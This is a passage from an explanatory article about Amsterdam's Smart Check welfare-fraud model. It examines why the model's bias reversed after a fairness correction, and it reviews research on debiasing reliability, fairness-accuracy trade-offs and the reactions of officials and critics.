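The training data differed greatly from the people applying for welfare. More than half of the training examples had the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model's scores depend on how common the label was in training. If half of the examples had the label, a score of 0.56 means that the applicant's features are 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27, times as common among people with the label as among others. Where only 7% of people deserve the label, the same features imply odds of 0.07 / 0.93 × 1.27, or a probability of about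 9%. For an applicant at the cut-off to have a 56% chance of deserving the label, the city would have had to raise the cut-off from 0.56 to about 0.94.

This calculation assumes that only the base rate changed. The true base rate among applicants is unknown, since the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged. But the calculation supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the rise in investigations.

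Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal harder to explain. The choice of cut-off can affect which group fares worse if the groups' scores are spread differently. Suppose 30% of blameless Dutch applicants and 20% of blameless non-Dutch applicants score above 0.56, but 5% of the Dutch group and 10% of the non-Dutch group score above 0.9. A cut-off of 0.56 is then worse for Dutch applicants, while a cut-off of 0.9 is worse for non-Dutch applicants. Nobody has shown that Smart Check's scores had this pattern.

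The correction may also have been too strong for the new applicants. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of one group and 18% of another. Adding four points to the first rate and taking four from the second makes both 14%. If later applicants would have had equal rates of 14% without the adjustment, the same adjustment produces rates of 18% and 10%. This could explain the reversal by nationality, since the city had tried to correct the model's bias on nationality. It explains the gender result less well because the city had not corrected for gender, although the nationality correction could have affected gender too if the proportions of men and women differed between nationalities.

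Past investigations are also an unusual sample because caseworkers chose whom to investigate. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied fairness corrections based on people whom earlier decision-makers had selected. Suppose that creditworthy people in two groups have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a bank used to lend to people in group A who scored above 40 but required 60 from group B. Its records therefore contain creditworthy people with scores of 40 to 100 from A and 60 to 100 from B. A "fair" model that accepted half of the creditworthy people recorded in each group would use cut-offs of 70 for A and 80 for B. Among all applicants, it would accept 30% of creditworthy people from A but only 20% from B.

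In this example, the correction looks fair in the records but leaves a bias against the group the bank had already treated more harshly. Kallus and Zhou proved that this happens under certain conditions, and found the same problem in data on the New York police's stop-and-frisk searches. In Amsterdam's pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, as caseworkers had done before. That fits the theory, but the first model learned from the same investigations and wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch people more often. It is also unknown whether the proof's conditions held in Amsterdam.

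Chance may have contributed too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, which is 22% more. If the model treated men and women alike, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the probability would be about 4%. A pilot of this size can therefore leave doubt about whether a 22% gap reflects more than chance.

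The city's records also leave some uncertainty. When officials reran parts of the analysis for Lighthouse Reports, they could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in the city's own report.

Researchers are developing ways to detect such problems before a model is used. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) presents a method for cases where the new population differs from the old one and correct labels exist only for selected people, as in Amsterdam. It assumes that people with the same features are as likely as before to deserve the label. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers changes in each group's base rate instead. A city would need to know which kind of change it faces, and could find out by having staff check a random sample of new applications,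 including ones the model did not flag.

### Debiasing on one sample and another

Corrections can fail even when the population stays the same. In *Debiasing classifiers* (2020), Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues tested three methods, including reweighting, on nine prediction tasks such as loan defaults and criminal reoffending. For each task, they divided the data into training and test sets in 100 different ways. Fairness on the test data varied widely in nearly all the experiments. A method that made a model fairer with one division could have no effect with another, or make the model less fair.

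This problem is worse for small groups. If a model wrongly flags 10% of a group and the test set contains only 50 people from that group, the measured rate could easily be 6% or 14%. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the fairness of a corrected model becomes more variable as a group's share of the data shrinks. Applying a correction only partly gave fairer results than applying it fully in 12 of 27 combinations of task and method. Each of these experiments split a single dataset, which made them easier than Amsterdam's move from past investigations to new applicants.

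A larger comparison also found no method that was reliably best. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) trained 5,440 models using seven debiasing methods and one ordinary training method, on 136 combinations of datasets and protected attributes. Many corrections changed the results by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods' rankings differed across datasets, partly depending on how easily the other features revealed the protected attribute. Nearly 60% of the datasets came from the United States, so the results may not represent other countries well.

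The choice of test cases can also make a correction look better than it is. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) evaluated methods that use language models to reduce bias on both a balanced test set and a randomly drawn one. The average measured bias was 36% to 138% higher on the random set, depending on the measure. A developer who reported only the balanced test would understate the bias that remains in ordinary cases.

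### What fairness costs in accuracy

Amsterdam's model became less fair and less effective in the pilot, but fairness and accuracy do not always conflict. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examined models for four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases. The models selected people at risk of jail for mental health support in Kansas, apartment buildings for safety inspections in San Jose, students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and school fundraising projects that might need advice.

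Without a correction, the models identified a much larger share of the people in need in some groups than in others. In the Kansas programme, the share was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalise these shares while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the cut-offs using data from one period and tested them on a later period. The disparities shrank greatly, and the proportion of correct choices changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes.

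The loss of accuracy can be small because the correction replaces only borderline cases. Suppose a programme has 500 places and the correction gives 25 of them to people from a different group. If 50% of the people it removes need help and 46% of those it adds do, the programme selects one fewer person who needs help, and the proportion of correct choices falls by 0.2 percentage points.

Rodolfa and colleagues expected a greater loss of accuracy where a programme has more places or where the data is much less predictive for one group. They tested one measure of fairness, on programmes that help people. Their method uses each person's group membership to make decisions, which Smart Check was designed to avoid. It also worked less consistently for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of the Kansas data.

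Simson and colleagues' results were less favourable, with gains in fairness often accompanied by losses in accuracy across their datasets. The two studies used different measures, and most of the methods Simson and colleagues tested changed the training or the data instead of the cut-offs. An organisation therefore has good reason to test whether a fairer model is less accurate instead of assuming that it must be.

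### What people concluded from the case

Some critics opposed Smart Check before there were any results. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop features such as age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council also thought that the experiment affected applicants' fundamental rights, so a low false positive rate would not have met its objections.

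Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that equalising errors by nationality could leave a bias against, say, migrant women. Such a bias would be hard to find. Dividing people by gender, two nationality groups, parenthood and four age groups gives 32 combinations, so a pilot with 1,600 applicants would average only 50 people in each. De Zwart took this as a reason not to build such systems, but the same difficulty applies to checking caseworkers for bias.

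Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that by ending the project, the city chose to go back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch people. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city promised a study of human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

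It is unclear whether the model in the pilot was more biased than the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, which would have made a comparison possible. The model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation, and that alone removed much of the case for using it.

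Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought the technical work had obscured political questions, such as when profiling people is justified. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte, and IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

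In 2026, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The university's news site, Cursor, covered it in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. Weerts concluded that these methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified or how badly it affects people. She also criticised developers for simply requiring equal numbers, because a model can meet that requirement in many ways that do not serve the purpose of equality.

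Amnesty International thinks the Dutch government has failed so often that it might be better to stop using algorithms for purposes such as fraud detection. Weerts partly agrees, but believes some algorithms could work if organisations built them properly. Nearly 30 Dutch organisations, including government bodies and universities, have written a voluntary agreement on how to apply fairness methods to profiling. Weerts doubts that doing all this well is always worth the expense, and suggests that preventing fraud may be a better use of the money.

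The Dutch government still treats Amsterdam as a model of openness. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) credits the city with helping to inspire a national register that now describes more than 1,300 algorithms. But published descriptions can be out of date. The entry for Smart Check lists it as "out of use", yet still states that the model assesses applications better than a staff member and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, although the pilot supported neither claim.

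De Zwart proposed that the city use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone wrongly flagged would receive an offer of help they cannot use, which is less serious than a needless investigation.
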